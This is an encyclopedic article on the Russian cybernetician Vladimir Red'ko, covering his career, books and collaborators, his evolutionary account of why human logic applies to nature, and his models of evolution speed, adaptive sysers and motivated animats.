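# Vladimir Red'ko: the career and ideas of a Russian evolutionary cybernetician

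## Career, books and collaborators

Vladimir Georgievich Red'ko (Владимир Георгиевич Редько) is a Russian physicist and cybernetician who builds mathematical and computer models of how intelligence evolved. He trained as a physicist and worked for years on the theory of magnetic memory devices at industrial institutes in Moscow. By 1998 he had moved to the Russian Academy of Sciences, and from 2007 his papers list its Scientific Research Institute for System Analysis (SRISA, НИИСИ) as his affiliation.

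Red'ko calls his subject evolutionary cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Red'ko uses equations and simulations to study how the systems by which living things control themselves and process information arose. In the 1990s he preferred the name "evolutionary biocybernetics", and *Towards the evolutionary biocybernetics* (Red'ko, 1995) defined the subject very broadly, to include models of the first self-copying molecules, general models of genetic evolution, genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection), the evolution of neural networks, and a theory of where human logic came from. He thought the theory of logic was the most fundamental part, and admitted that nobody had developed it yet.

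He later studied that missing part under the name of cognitive evolution, the evolution of the abilities by which organisms come to know their environment. Red'ko (2006), in *Каков естественный путь к искусственному интеллекту?* ("What is the natural way to artificial intelligence?"), described it as a series of "intellectual inventions". The first is the inborn reflex. The next are habituation, in which an animal stops reacting to a stimulus that turns out not to matter, and the conditioned reflex, a learned response to a neutral signal that has repeatedly preceded something important, such as food. The series continues with chains of reflexes and eventually reaches logic.

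Red'ko turned for tools to adaptive behaviour research, a field that took shape around a 1990 conference and builds artificial organisms able to adjust to their surroundings. These organisms, which can be programs or robots, are called animats, from "animal" and "robot". In Red'ko's account, the field has a minimum and a maximum programme. The minimum is to find the architectures that let an animal or a robot live in a changing environment. The maximum, which is more or less his own problem, is to explain how animal cognition evolved and led to human intelligence.

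Researchers in adaptive behaviour usually work like engineers, inventing a control system that produces the right behaviour and supposing that real animals must have something like it, without tying it to particular neurons or molecules. Red'ko (2007), in *Модели адаптивного поведения и проблема происхождения интеллекта* ("Models of adaptive behaviour and the problem of the origin of intelligence"), defended this method by comparing it to thermodynamics, which describes heat well without following single molecules, while statistical physics separately explains heat at the molecular level. The comparison slightly overstates the method's strength, because physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules and adaptive behaviour research had no such derivation.

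### From magnets to evolution

Red'ko earned his first doctorate at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1978. Principia Cybernetica's *About Vladimir Red'ko* (1998) lists three industrial employers: the State Research and Development Institute of Physical Problems, the Central Research and Development Technological Institute, and the Research and Development Institute of Materials Science. There he did theoretical work on magnetic domain walls and vertical Bloch lines. A magnetic material divides into domains, regions where the atomic magnets all point the same way. A domain wall is the thin layer where that direction reverses between neighbouring domains. The direction can rotate either way as it reverses, and a Bloch line marks the place inside the wall where the rotation switches from one way to the other. Both domain walls and Bloch lines hold their shape as they move, as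 a solitary wave does, so they are candidates for carrying bits in a memory device. Red'ko also studied the physics of such devices.

In 1979, a year after his doctorate, he took up a different question: "Why and how did highly organized biological information systems arise through evolution?" His 1995 paper still gives his address as the materials institute in Zelenograd, a microelectronics town, so he worked on evolution for some sixteen years while employed in the electronics industry.

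An early result, from 1986, concerned the speed of evolution. In the version that Red'ko, in *Модели предбиологической и ранних стадий биологической эволюции* ("Models of prebiological evolution and the early stages of biological evolution"), presents on his lecture slides, each organism is a string of N binary symbols and one string is the best possible. Fitness falls with distance from it, as f = exp(−βρ), where ρ counts the symbols that differ and β is the strength of selection. Organisms reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each symbol mutates with probability P. The population then comes one symbol closer to the best string in about 1/(NP) + 1/β generations. The first term is the wait for a useful mutation and the second is the time selection needs to spread it. Over the whole distance this gives

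T ~ 1/P + N/β.

With roughly one mutation per genome per generation and strong selection, T is on the order of N generations. The population must also be about N, because in a much smaller population chance would fix symbols before selection could act. Evolution therefore involves about N² organisms in total, although there are 2ᴺ possible strings.

Red'ko applied the estimate to bacteria and mammals. For a bacterium with a genome of about 10⁷ bits and a lifetime of an hour, the search takes a thousand years. For a mammal with 10¹⁰ bits and a year per generation, it takes 10¹⁰ years. He calls the model a very rough approximation and offers the figures as support for the view that Darwinian evolution could have produced organisms. The bacterial figure supports this view. The mammalian figure is more than twice the age of the Earth, though mammals did not begin from a random string. The model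 also makes the search easy because every corrected symbol immediately raises fitness. Red'ko partly answers this objection with a model from his first profession. He gets similar estimates when the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet with many competing optima, determines fitness.

In 1990 he published a model of how the first control system might have arisen. It starts from the syser ("system of self-reproduction"), a scheme by the geneticists Vadim Ratner and V. V. Shamin for a minimal self-copying entity: a strand that stores the instructions, an enzyme that copies the strand, and an enzyme that translates it into more enzymes. Red'ko's "adaptive syser" adds two enzymes. One monitors the surroundings and, when they turn hostile, switches on production of the other, which keeps synthesis going. In the model, the plain syser outcompetes the adaptive one in constantly good conditions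 because it uses no resources on monitoring, while the adaptive syser wins in constantly hostile ones. When conditions alternate, the adaptive syser survives only if hostile periods take up more than a certain share of the time, which depends partly on the resources that monitoring uses. Red'ko's 1995 paper treats the adaptive syser as an inborn reflex at the molecular level, the lowest step on his ladder of inventions.

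The same year brought his second degree, Doctor of Science, from the State Research and Development Institute of Physical Problems. Russia has two doctorates. The first, Candidate of Sciences, corresponds roughly to a PhD. The Doctor of Science degree stands above it: it requires a second thesis, normally after years of independent research, and has no exact counterpart in Britain or the United States. The thesis title in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vladimir G. Red'ko* is "Principles of creating magnetic microelectronics neural circuits", so by then his two interests had met, at least in hardware. (The English-language journal page for his 2006 article, Redko (2006), in *What is the Natural Way towards Artificial Intelligence?*, calls him a Candidate of Science. The article itself has Doctor, which agrees with the 1995 degree.)

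### Posts and institutes

By 1998 Red'ko was a senior researcher in the nonlinear dynamics sector of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, an Academy institute in Moscow. In *Модели адаптивного поведения* ("Models of adaptive behaviour"), Red'ko (2004) gave his affiliation as the Institute of Optical Neural Technologies, also part of the Academy. In 2006 he was its deputy director for science.

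That institute then became part of SRISA. A company-registry record, OpenSanctions' *Институт оптико-нейронных технологий Российской академии наук*, lists SRISA as the institute's legal successor but gives no date. Red'ko's papers narrow the date. His 2006 article lists the optical institute, his 2007 article lists SRISA, and *Adaptive behaviour models* (Red'ko, 2008) lists the "Center for Optical Neural Technologies" within SRISA. The 2007 article still gives the postcode of the old institute's registered address on Vavilova Street, not that of SRISA's headquarters, so his affiliation probably changed while his office stayed in the same place.

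SRISA's parent organisation has since changed too. The participant list in *Семинар "Педагогика ИИ"* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 seminar at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute, places SRISA under the Kurchatov Institute, a national research centre best known for nuclear physics. Red'ko was not among the participants, and the transcript gives no information about his position.

Sokhova's 2021 thesis summary, *Исследование методов поиска решений в агент-ориентированных системах* ("A study of methods of finding solutions in agent-based systems"), lists Red'ko as chief researcher, the top research grade in the Russian system, at the Center for Optical Neural Technologies. This is the latest dated document that gives his post, and his present post is not on public record. His dblp bibliography, *Vladimir G. Red'ko*, as updated in June 2025, ends with a paper from 2023.

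### Books

Red'ko's first book, *Evolutionary Cybernetics* (2001), shares its title with a lecture course he put online in 1999. The fullest statement of the programme is *Evolution, Neural Networks, Intelligence* (*Эволюция, нейронные сети, интеллект*), first published in 2005. The seventh edition (Red'ko, 2011) covers the whole field in 224 pages, with a preface by the mathematician Georgy Malinetsky. The first chapter is a philosophical discussion of how one might approach a theory of the origin of thinking. The second covers the chemistry before life and includes the estimate of evolutionary speed and the adaptive syser. The book then covers population genetics, Motoo Kimura's neutral theory (that most molecular change spreads by chance) and Stuart Kauffman's networks of randomly connected logical elements. After chapters on genetic algorithms and artificial neural networks, it turns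 to artificial life and finally to adaptive behaviour, where Red'ko presents his own "Grasshopper" model of purposeful behaviour and the Animat Brain project, a general design for an animat's control system.

Much of this is other people's work, and the table of contents resembles a textbook's. Red'ko's own contribution is the order, which presents molecules, genes, neural networks and robots as stages in a single account of control.

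He also edited *От моделей поведения к искусственному интеллекту* ("From Models of Behaviour to Artificial Intelligence"), a 456-page collective volume (Red'ko, 2006). It represents the small Russian community in adaptive behaviour research, which Red'ko described at the time as a handful of enthusiasts. Valentin Nepomnyashchikh modelled how animals search. Alexander Zhdanov worked on autonomous control with an apparatus of emotions, Lev Stankevich on the control of humanoid robots, and Anatoly Samarin on neural networks for robot behaviour. Red'ko's own group combined evolutionary methods with neural networks. Red'ko liked to cite the field's Soviet forerunners. In the 1960s, Mikhail Tsetlin studied simple automata that adapt to their environment. Mikhail Bongard led a project named "Animal", on artificial organisms with a hierarchy of goals.

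In 2011 Red'ko, L. A. Zinchenko and V. M. Kureichik co-edited a volume on bionic information systems and their applications. LENAND/URSS published his monograph *Modelling Cognitive Evolution: Towards a Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Thinking* in Moscow in 2015.

### Collaborators

The years in this table come from dblp, except Sokhova's 2021 entry, which is a Russian journal article, Sokhova and Red'ko (2021), in *A self-organization model for autonomous agents in a decentralized environment*.

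| Co-author | Years of joint papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail Burtsev | 2001, 2004, 2006, 2016 | Purposeful behaviour in artificial life; animat control; planning by New Caledonian crows |
| Danil Prokhorov | 2004, 2005, 2006, 2010 | Animat control; learning and evolution in adaptive agents |
| Oleg Mosalov | 2005, 2006 | Learning and evolution; animat control |
| Valentin Nepomnyashchikh | 2006, 2015 | Animat control; planning by New Caledonian crows |
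| Konstantin Anokhin | 2006 | Animat control |
| Zarema Sokhova | 2017, 2021, 2022 | Economic agents; an agent that forms its own knowledge base |
| Alexei Samsonovich | 2023 | Computer models of insight |

Burtsev was Red'ko's doctoral student as well as his co-author, and received his degree from the Keldysh Institute in 2005. Red'ko also supervised Sokhova's Candidate thesis, although the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only Burtsev as his student. The 2006 paper on the Animat Brain had the largest team, with seven authors. They included the neurobiologist Konstantin Anokhin, whose grandfather, the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin, devised the theory of the nervous system on which the project is based.

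Sokhova's thesis applied Red'ko's agents to economics. In the basic model, investors and producers share information before each round of investment. Producers announce their capital, investors announce how much they intend to invest, and producers revise their figures. This exchange repeats, typically thirty times, before anyone invests. Sokhova found that when inflation and depreciation took 5 per cent of all capital in each period, the community survived only with these exchanges. The result depends on agents disclosing their true intentions, though one variant in the thesis deals with "dishonest" competition.

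Two better-known people are sometimes mentioned alongside Red'ko, but dblp lists neither as his co-author. Valentin Turchin, a physicist and cybernetician, wrote *The Phenomenon of Science*, a history of evolution as a sequence of metasystem transitions, in which several systems come under a new control system and form a higher level. In *Пролегомены к теории происхождения мышления* ("Prolegomena to a theory of the origin of thinking"), Red'ko (2004) thanked Turchin and four others for discussions that had stimulated the essay. He also took from Turchin the idea that animals carry models of the world and use them to predict, but objected that the book does not directly address why human thinking should apply to nature at all. Red'ko also wrote a series of articles for Principia Cybernetica, the web encyclopedia that Turchin helped to found, beginning with *Mathematical Modeling of Evolution*.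 dblp covers few Russian journals, so it could have missed a joint paper with Turchin, but Red'ko cites none in the 2004 essay.

Red'ko has a weaker connection to Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher. Red'ko contributed a chapter, "The Natural Way to Artificial Intelligence", to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 collection that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.

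## Why human logic applies to nature

In his chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Red'ko asks why mathematical results hold for real objects. Physics depends on mathematics, yet a mathematician can prove theorems without looking at the physical world. In his 2004 essay, Red'ko called this question, together with the question of how thinking evolved, the main problem that concerns him. He wrote the essay in 2002, straight after a conference round table that had run out of time.

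In 1995 Red'ko had given a more concrete version. A physicist describes a phenomenon with a differential equation and solves it by pure deduction. Red'ko thought that applying this deduction to the phenomenon needed proof, because it is not obvious that physical objects obey the rules of human logic. Mathematical logic covers what the rules are and how to use them correctly, but he wanted to know why the rules are as they are and why it is possible to use them correctly at all.

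The example contains two puzzles, which Red'ko tends to treat as one. The first, about logic, is why an equation's solution is true of a phenomenon if the equation is. The solution holds because solving the equation only draws out what it already implies. The second is why nature follows equations that people can write down, and a theory of where logic came from would not settle that. Mathematicians are also less cut off from the world than the prison cell suggests. Newton, for example, developed calculus partly to describe motion.

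### From Hume to Lorenz

Red'ko traces his question to David Hume, who asked in 1748 what entitles us to say that one event causes another. After many times seeing one billiard ball hit a second and the second move, we conclude that the hit causes the movement. Hume could find no ground for this conclusion except habit and an inner feeling that makes us expect the second event when we see the first. Red'ko takes this as a doubt about whether people can know the world at all. But Hume still thought people needed the idea of cause. Scarfe (2012) points out in *Skepticism Concerning Causality* that Hume thought the idea had survival value, which already suggests a biological answer.

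Immanuel Kant took the doubt seriously, but he also saw that Newton's physics plainly worked. He concluded that the mind has a fixed, a priori system of categories and rules of inference, including cause and effect, which exists before any experience and gives experience its form. In his view, our understanding prescribes these laws to nature rather than learning them from it. Red'ko, borrowing a term from physics, describes Kant as working in the "approximation" of fixed adult thinking, meaning that Kant studied how this system operates without asking where it came from. Red'ko supposes that Kant would have asked if he had known Darwin's theory, since he had already proposed an account of how the solar system formed.

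In 1941 Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, argued in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* that Kant's categories are functions of the brain, which fits the world for the same reason as any other organ. A horse's hoof is suited to the steppe before the horse is born, and a fish's fin is suited to water before the fish hatches. The categories likewise come before each individual's experience, but they result from the species' long contact with its surroundings.

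Red'ko (2010), in *Modeling of cognitive evolution as a perspective direction of investigations*, concluded that Kant and Lorenz had in effect shown that his question has no answer unless one considers how thinking evolved. This is too strong, because Kant did have an answer. He held that logic fits nature as we experience it because our minds give that experience its form. Lorenz's account replaces this answer but gives up something Kant cared about. *Kants Lehre vom Apriori in ihrem Verhältnis zu Darwins Evolutionstheorie* (2003) notes that Kant's forms are absolutely necessary, whereas forms that depend on heredity and changing environments could have been different. Kalinin thinks Darwinism is the link missing from Kant's system, but accepts that adding it means substantially rebuilding the system.

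Lorenz was willing to give up the claim that our inherited forms of thought are necessary. He called them "working hypotheses", good enough for survival but not absolute. He compared them to the dots of a newspaper photograph, which form a picture from a distance but not under a magnifying glass, and he thought the ideas of space and cause were already failing in atomic physics. He even included arithmetic, comparing it to a dredging machine that counts its own shovels. Two plus two make exactly four while the shovels are empty, but no two real shovelfuls are equal, so the sum applies only approximately to apples or rams. This is an odd argument, since one can count apples without supposing that they are equal. Red'ko quotes Lorenz on the hoof and the fin but leaves this part out. It matters to Red'ko's question, because Lorenz explains why thinking applies roughly to the part of nature our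 ancestors lived in, and Red'ko wants to know why it applies to physics.

Red'ko complained in 2004 that philosophers did not appreciate how serious the question was. He cited Karl Popper's two theses of evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of evolution. The first is that the human ability to know results from natural selection, and the second is that scientific theories improve through their own Darwinian process. In Red'ko's view, philosophers treated the first as nearly trivial and worked on the second. He had read a great many articles in the Russian journal *Voprosy Filosofii* and found none that posed his problem.

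Philosophers elsewhere had posed a similar question. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter finds versions of the evolutionary answer in Darwin, Spencer, Mach and Boltzmann, and cites objections by Thomas Nagel (1986) and Alvin Plantinga (1993). William S. Cooper's book *The Evolution of Reason* (2001) went further than Red'ko. According to the blog Evolving Thoughts, Cooper reduces logic to decision theory, and decision theory to evolutionary theory.

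### The argument and its first two steps

Red'ko never numbered the steps of his argument, but they amount to this:

1. Human thinking is a product of evolution.
2. Cognitive abilities helped animals adapt to their surroundings, and natural selection preserved them for that reason.
3. The rules of human logic grew out of these animal abilities.
4. The rules therefore apply to nature, because nature shaped the abilities from which they grew.

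The first step relies on evolutionary theory, which biologists developed using the kind of thinking that Red'ko wants to support. George (2005), in *Are logical inferences hardwired into our brains?*, raises this problem with a similar story, without mentioning Red'ko. In that story, a person who sees that "if a tiger is nearby, it's best to run" and "a tiger is nearby" together imply "it's best to run" is more likely to live long enough to have children. George says the story does not justify the inference, because he assumed that the inference was correct in order to tell it.

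This defeats part of what Red'ko hoped for. In 2004 he presented a choice between doubting all scientific knowledge and finding grounds for thinking itself. A theory that uses logic cannot supply such grounds to someone who doubts logic, though it can still explain why we reason well. Biologists who study how eyes evolved use their own eyes to examine fossils, and nobody thinks this invalidates their results. Schechter, who is not writing about Red'ko either, takes a similar view. He argues that our success in deductive reasoning is striking and that it would be unsatisfying to call it a cosmic accident, but he does not assume that people need an explanation for it before they are justified in reasoning.

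The second step has a different weakness, since useful behaviour need not come from true beliefs. An animal that takes every rustle for a predator will usually be wrong, but its caution may help it live longer. Plantinga argued more generally that it is hard to say how the content of a belief affects behaviour, and that unless it does, selection for useful behaviour gives no reason to expect true beliefs. Koons discusses Plantinga's related argument that our grasp of logic and arithmetic supports theism.

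The best reply is to separate beliefs from the rules for combining them. In Schechter's example, an organism believes that a predator is in one of two groves and then learns that it is not in the second. The organism benefits from concluding that the predator is in the first, and a rule that gave the wrong result could kill it. The organism also applies this rule to beliefs about food and shelter, so the rule has no safe direction in which to err, unlike a judgment about a rustle. The example also answers the complaint that deduction gives no new information and so could not have helped anyone survive, because the organism already had both facts and still gains by combining them.

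Lorenz's second reply is that animals with very different nervous systems cope with the same regularities in the world. He compares them to independent witnesses whose accounts of an event broadly agree. This agreement gives us reason to believe that the regularities are real, just as it would give a judge reason to believe the witnesses.

Both replies work best for ordinary surroundings. Our ancestors gained nothing by reasoning correctly about electrons, and Red'ko remarks that intuition has trouble with quantum mechanics. He could answer that logic has no subject matter of its own, so a rule that is valid for predators is also valid for electrons. He would then have to explain why selection produced a general rule instead of several narrow ones for food and danger. One possible reason is that general ideas save memory and processing time. Red'ko makes this point in his 2010 paper, although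 he applies it to concepts and does not mention rules.

### The mathematician and the dog

Red'ko supports the third step with a comparison that he repeated for fifteen years. Modus ponens is the rule of logic that from "A" and "if A then B" one may conclude "B". He writes it as

{A, A → B} ⇒ B.

In Ivan Pavlov's experiments a dog hears a sound and then gets food, which makes it salivate. After a number of repetitions, the dog's memory holds a link from the sound to the food. The next time the sound comes, the dog expects food and salivates. Red'ko writes this "inference" in the same form:

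{signal, signal → food} ⇒ food.

Red'ko thinks the dog's memory may contain a network of such links between notions like "food", "meat" and "danger". In his view, something like Hume's inner feeling makes the dog connect the sound with the food, and he suggests looking for the neural network that produces that feeling.

His 1995 paper had compared conditioning with a different rule: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The sound precedes the food and the food precedes salivation, so the sound comes to precede salivation. This version is more modest because it describes only what the dog does, while the later one also describes what the dog expects.

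Red'ko concedes that the mathematician's inference is deductive, while the dog's is inductive, a generalisation from experience. In 2010 he added that the arrow in the mathematician's formula means that B follows formally from A, whereas the arrow in the dog's means that one event follows another in time, a connection the dog remembers. He still considers the two inferences analogous, since each depends on a relation of consequence.

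The concession is serious because a sound can come without food, so a learned expectation can fail, while a valid deduction cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Red'ko could have defended the comparison by separating learning the link from using it. Learning the link is inductive and can go wrong, but using it could still be modus ponens. If the link means that food always follows the sound, the dog's conclusion is valid, and a missing meal shows only that the link was false, just as a mathematician can reason validly from a false premise.

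However, the dog's link between the sound and food looks more like an expectation that varies in strength than a rule that food always follows the sound. In Red'ko's own summary of the physiology, the animal at first responds to similar sounds too, and later only to the right one. The response can also be extinguished and then return several hours later. If food usually but not always follows the sound, the dog cannot validly conclude that food is coming now.

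A further difficulty for Red'ko is that Lorenz had already compared conditioning with causal thought and distinguished the two. Even kidney secretion, which involves no thought, can become a conditioned reflex. Lightning regularly comes before thunder, but an electrical discharge causes both. An animal can learn the sequence by association, but finding the discharge takes causal thought. Lorenz saw the two abilities as being like separate organs for coping with the same regularity in the world. Two abilities that do the same job need not share an ancestor, just as the fins in Lorenz's example evolved independently in fishes, mammals and cephalopods. The resemblance between the dog's inference and the mathematician's is therefore weak evidence that one grew out of the other.

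In his 2010 paper, Red'ko cautiously conjectures that the simplest deductive rules may have arisen by generalising inductive ones. He does not work out the process, but one can imagine an animal with many particular links, such as sound to meat or smell to danger. If it came to represent what all these links have in common, it would have a rule for any A and any B. As a starting point, Red'ko suggests work by E. E. Vityaev and A. V. Demin on the "inductive logic" of animats, which he thinks researchers could extend to study the change from inductive to deductive logic.

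But modus ponens is only one rule of deduction. Another, which Schechter lists among the basic rules, lets one suppose A, derive B and conclude "if A then B" without believing A. Nothing in the dog's behaviour corresponds to this rule.

Another difficulty Schechter raises is that natural selection could at most favour rules that have worked in fact, whereas modus ponens works necessarily. He thinks evolutionary accounts can meet this difficulty. Red'ko could reply that evolution only had to produce creatures that use the rule, which is valid because of what "if" means, however anyone came to use it. But Schechter also points out that explaining why we use a particular rule does not explain why we use a reliable one. A history that leads from conditioning to modus ponens would therefore be incomplete. Red'ko would also have to show that selection kept the rule because its conclusions were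 true, so the third step depends on the second.

### The ladder of inventions

If logic did grow out of conditioning, there should be stages in between. Red'ko's 2007 chapter gives the most detailed account of the series of "intelligent inventions".

| Invention | Red'ko's example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn reflex | The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes to process lactose when glucose runs out, and stops when glucose returns | The genome holds information about states of the environment |
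| Habituation | A single-celled animal twitches less and less at repeated drops of water | Short-term individual memory |
| Conditioned reflex | Pavlov's dog | Long-term memory of a link between events |
| Instrumental conditioning | An animal finds out for itself which response brings a reward | The response is new to the animal |
| Chains of reflexes | An animal builds a sequence of responses | New links rest on links already in memory |
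| Problem solving | Wolfgang Köhler's apes use sticks and boxes to reach food | A model of the surroundings, used to predict and plan |
| Human logic | Propositional and predicate calculus | Explicit rules of inference |

The lower levels form a convincing series because each has a definite kind of memory. A bacterium's memory is inherited. In W. Kinastowski's experiments on single-celled animals, habituation took 10 to 30 minutes to form and lasted one to three hours. A conditioned reflex lasts several weeks in simpler vertebrates and up to several years in more complex ones. Red'ko places the adaptive syser on the first level and Tsetlin's automata roughly on the second.

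Red'ko's descriptions become vague at the higher levels. He writes that the apes "obviously" use certain models and a certain logic, but he does not say which. The next level is formal logic. He does not give language a separate level, although he later added it to his research plan. He admits that the existing models are fragmentary and that none describes a transition from one level to the next.

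For a general account of such transitions he turns to Turchin's metasystem transitions. He writes one as

S′ = C + ΣSᵢ,

where the Sᵢ are the original systems, C is the new control system and S′ is the system at the higher level. S′ can then become one of the parts in a further transition. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and C. Joslyn give the multicellular organism as the classic example. At first the only control consists in holding the cells together, but further transitions produce tissues, organs and a nervous system. The transition also creates a new kind of activity, control of the old one. Turchin describes the evolution of thought as a series of such steps:

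- control of position = movement
- control of movement = irritability, or simple reflex
- control of irritability = complex reflex
- control of reflex = associating, or conditioned reflex
- control of associating = human thinking
- control of human thinking = culture

Red'ko takes from this a general scheme for how control becomes more complex in evolution, but he uses Pyotr Anokhin's theory of functional systems to explain how behaviour works in detail. One possible reading of Red'ko's 2010 conjecture also comes from Turchin's fifth step. Unlike a dog, which acts on the associations it has, a thinker can form associations deliberately, compare them and reject some, and rules of logic could be part of that control.

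The scheme does not show that this happened. Turchin and Joslyn say that their description lets one identify a transition without knowing the exact structure of the systems. This makes it easy to apply to cases as different as armies and computer languages, but it leaves open how C arises or what it does in the brain. Turchin's list also does not match Red'ko's ladder. It goes directly from associating to human thinking, while Red'ko puts chains of reflexes and Köhler's apes in between, so it does not help with the levels where Red'ko's account is least detailed. Ten years after the chapter, *On the way to the modeling of thinking* (Red'ko and Sokhova, 2017) was still proposing a "preliminary program" for studying cognitive evolution, along with initial models.

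## Models of learning and evolution

The models Red'ko built are on the lower rungs of his ladder of inventions or below it. The earliest describe molecules that copy themselves, and the later ones simulate agents that learn during their lives. He kept the models simple so that he could follow every step. Because he also chose the rules, he may have built part of each result into the model.

### Strings that copy themselves

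In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen proposed a model of how the first hereditary molecules might have evolved. Strands of RNA copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and those that copy fastest take over. Because errors keep producing near-copies of the best strand, the population settles into a mix of that strand and its variants, which Eigen called a quasispecies.

Red'ko based his estimate of the speed of evolution on a version with strings of N binary symbols. In each generation, selection fills the n places in the new population by spinning a roulette wheel n times. Each string's sector of the wheel is proportional to its fitness, so a fit string may be copied several times and a poor one not at all. Each symbol then flips with probability P. A random string starts with about N/2 wrong symbols. In a simulation with N = 500, selection picked out the best of the random strings within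 one generation, and after that the population improved only as fast as useful mutations appeared.

The roulette wheel also introduces chance, and Red'ko's 2014 survey of his estimates uses a game to show the effect of chance alone. The game starts with n balls, some black and some white. In each generation, every ball is duplicated and then half of the balls are removed at random. Colour does not affect survival, but one colour eventually always makes up the whole population, typically after about 2n generations. Because of this drift, Red'ko's estimate requires a population of about N.

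For strings of 1,000 symbols, with one mutation per string per generation (P = 1/1,000) and selection strength β = 1, his formula gives

T ~ 1/P + N/β = 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 generations,

which he rounds to "of the order of N". With a population of 1,000, about a million strings take part in the search. An exhaustive search would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰¹. The formula is deliberately rough. An older version, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Estimation of the evolution rate*, leaves out the selection term and counts only the half of the symbols that start wrong, which gives 500 generations. In simulations that Red'ko ran with Yu. R. Tsoy, the time to the first perfect string grew in a straight line with N, and the line gives about 370 generations for N = 1,000. With four letters instead of two, as in real RNA, the estimate rises to 3N.

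Exhaustive search is a weak baseline, however. Red'ko himself notes that a much simpler method, flipping each symbol in turn and keeping the change if fitness rises, would need only 1,000 trials. This works because every symbol contributes separately to fitness. He tried a harder case, the "narrow channel", in which only N + 1 strings can live and the symbols have to change in one fixed order. In a simplified version of it, the search took somewhat more than N generations. But each correct step still brings an immediate advantage, so we can learn little from the model about features that are useful only when several parts are in place. His spin-glass variant has about 10⁸⁷ false peaks at N = 1,000, and there the population stops at a good peak, not necessarily the best.

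The estimate also assumes that P falls as N grows, so a string ten times longer must be copied ten times more accurately. Eigen's group calculated that the first RNA strands could not have exceeded about 100 nucleotides, given how reliably nucleotides pair. A string of 1,000 would therefore need some copying machinery. In *Models of molecular-genetic systems origin*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Red'ko concedes that such models cannot explain how life really began, because they rest on plausible assumptions rather than strong experimental evidence.

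### A control system before cells

Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed that the machinery arose as a hypercycle, a ring of RNA strands in which each strand codes for an enzyme that speeds up the copying of the next. Red'ko preferred the syser, in which a single enzyme copies the whole strand, because it is closer to a real organism. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Sysers* compares the syser to John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. The strand corresponds to von Neumann's tape of instructions, one enzyme to the part that copies the tape, and the other enzyme to the part that builds what the tape describes.

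In *Adaptive syser*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Red'ko mathematically models the competition between the plain and the adaptive syser. The adaptive syser has two extra enzymes, an adapter and a regulator that controls it. Environment A contains the usual food, while environment B contains a substance that is useless until the adapter converts it into that food. The adaptive syser constantly makes a little of the regulator. Each syser occupies its own droplet, which grows as the molecules multiply, and the type whose droplets grow faster displaces the other.

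In environment A, leaving out a common factor, the two growth rates are

plain syser: a₀a₁a₂ / [a₀a₁ + a₂(a₁ + a₂)]

adaptive syser: a₀a₁a₂ / [a₀a₁ + a₂(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)]

Here a₀ is the rate of copying the strand, a₁ and a₂ are the rates of making the copying and translating enzymes, and a₃ is the rate of making the regulator. The formulas differ only in a₃, which slows the adaptive syser. In environment B the plain syser does not grow.

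Suppose that the basic rates are all 1 in both environments, the regulator's rate is 0.1, and the adapter's rate in B is 1. The plain syser grows at 0.333 in A, and the adaptive one grows at 0.323 in A and 0.244 in B. The adaptive syser outgrows the plain one if B prevails more than about 4 per cent of the time. If the regulator's rate were also 1, this threshold would rise to about 29 per cent. Red'ko concludes more generally that a new invention has a selective advantage when its benefits exceed its drawbacks.

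The calculation assumes that the mix of molecules in a droplet settles quickly after each change of environment. It also assumes that the plain syser survives bad periods undamaged, which favours that syser because real molecules break down. More importantly, Red'ko starts with an enzyme that already recognises the environment and controls the right product. He shows when such an enzyme would spread once it existed, but not how it could arise.

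### What motivation adds

A syser responds only to its surroundings, whereas an animal's behaviour also depends on its own state. A hungry animal and a well-fed one may treat the same neighbour differently. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001) asked whether the use of such internal signals would evolve.

The agents live in a row of 900 cells, where patches of grass appear at random and last 20 steps. Each agent occupies one cell and perceives only that cell and the two beside it. It can rest, move left or right, jump several cells, eat, or try to mate with either neighbour. Resting uses 1 unit of energy, eating 2, moving 4, and jumping or mating 20. A patch of grass supplies 200 units, and a child receives 1,000 from its parents. An agent with no energy dies.

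Two numbers represent the agent's needs. If R is its energy, the motivation to find food is

M_E = max{(R₀ − R)/R₀, 0}

and the motivation to mate is

M_R = min{R/R₁, 1},

with R₀ = 10,000 and R₁ = 5,000. An agent with 2,500 units has a food motivation of 0.75 and a mating motivation of 0.5.

A single layer of artificial neurons controls each agent's behaviour. It has nine inputs: grass in the three cells, the presence of a neighbour on each side, each neighbour's motivation to mate, and the agent's own two motivations. Every input connects to each of seven possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the strongest output. The 63 connection weights are the genome. A child takes each weight from one parent at random, with a small mutation. The agents do not learn during their lives. The model does not rank them by fitness, and they leave descendants if they find food and a neighbour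 willing to mate.

The simulation began with 200 identical agents that had simple instincts to eat grass, approach it, mate with any neighbour, and jump away when hemmed in on both sides. The weights from the motivation inputs started at zero, so at first the motivations had no effect. The modellers then compared this population with one whose motivation inputs they had disabled.

| Chance of grass appearing in a cell at each step | Without motivations | With motivations |
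|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Dies out | Dies out |
| 1 in 200 | Dies out | Survives |
| 1 in 20 | Survives | Survives, with a larger population |

Without motivations, the agents ended up with three reflexes: eat if there is grass, mate if there is a neighbour, otherwise rest. Evolution had added only the last. With motivations, the same reflexes came under a second level of control, in which low energy suppressed mating and high energy switched it on. Burtsev and colleagues compare this change with Turchin's metasystem transition from simple to complex reflexes.

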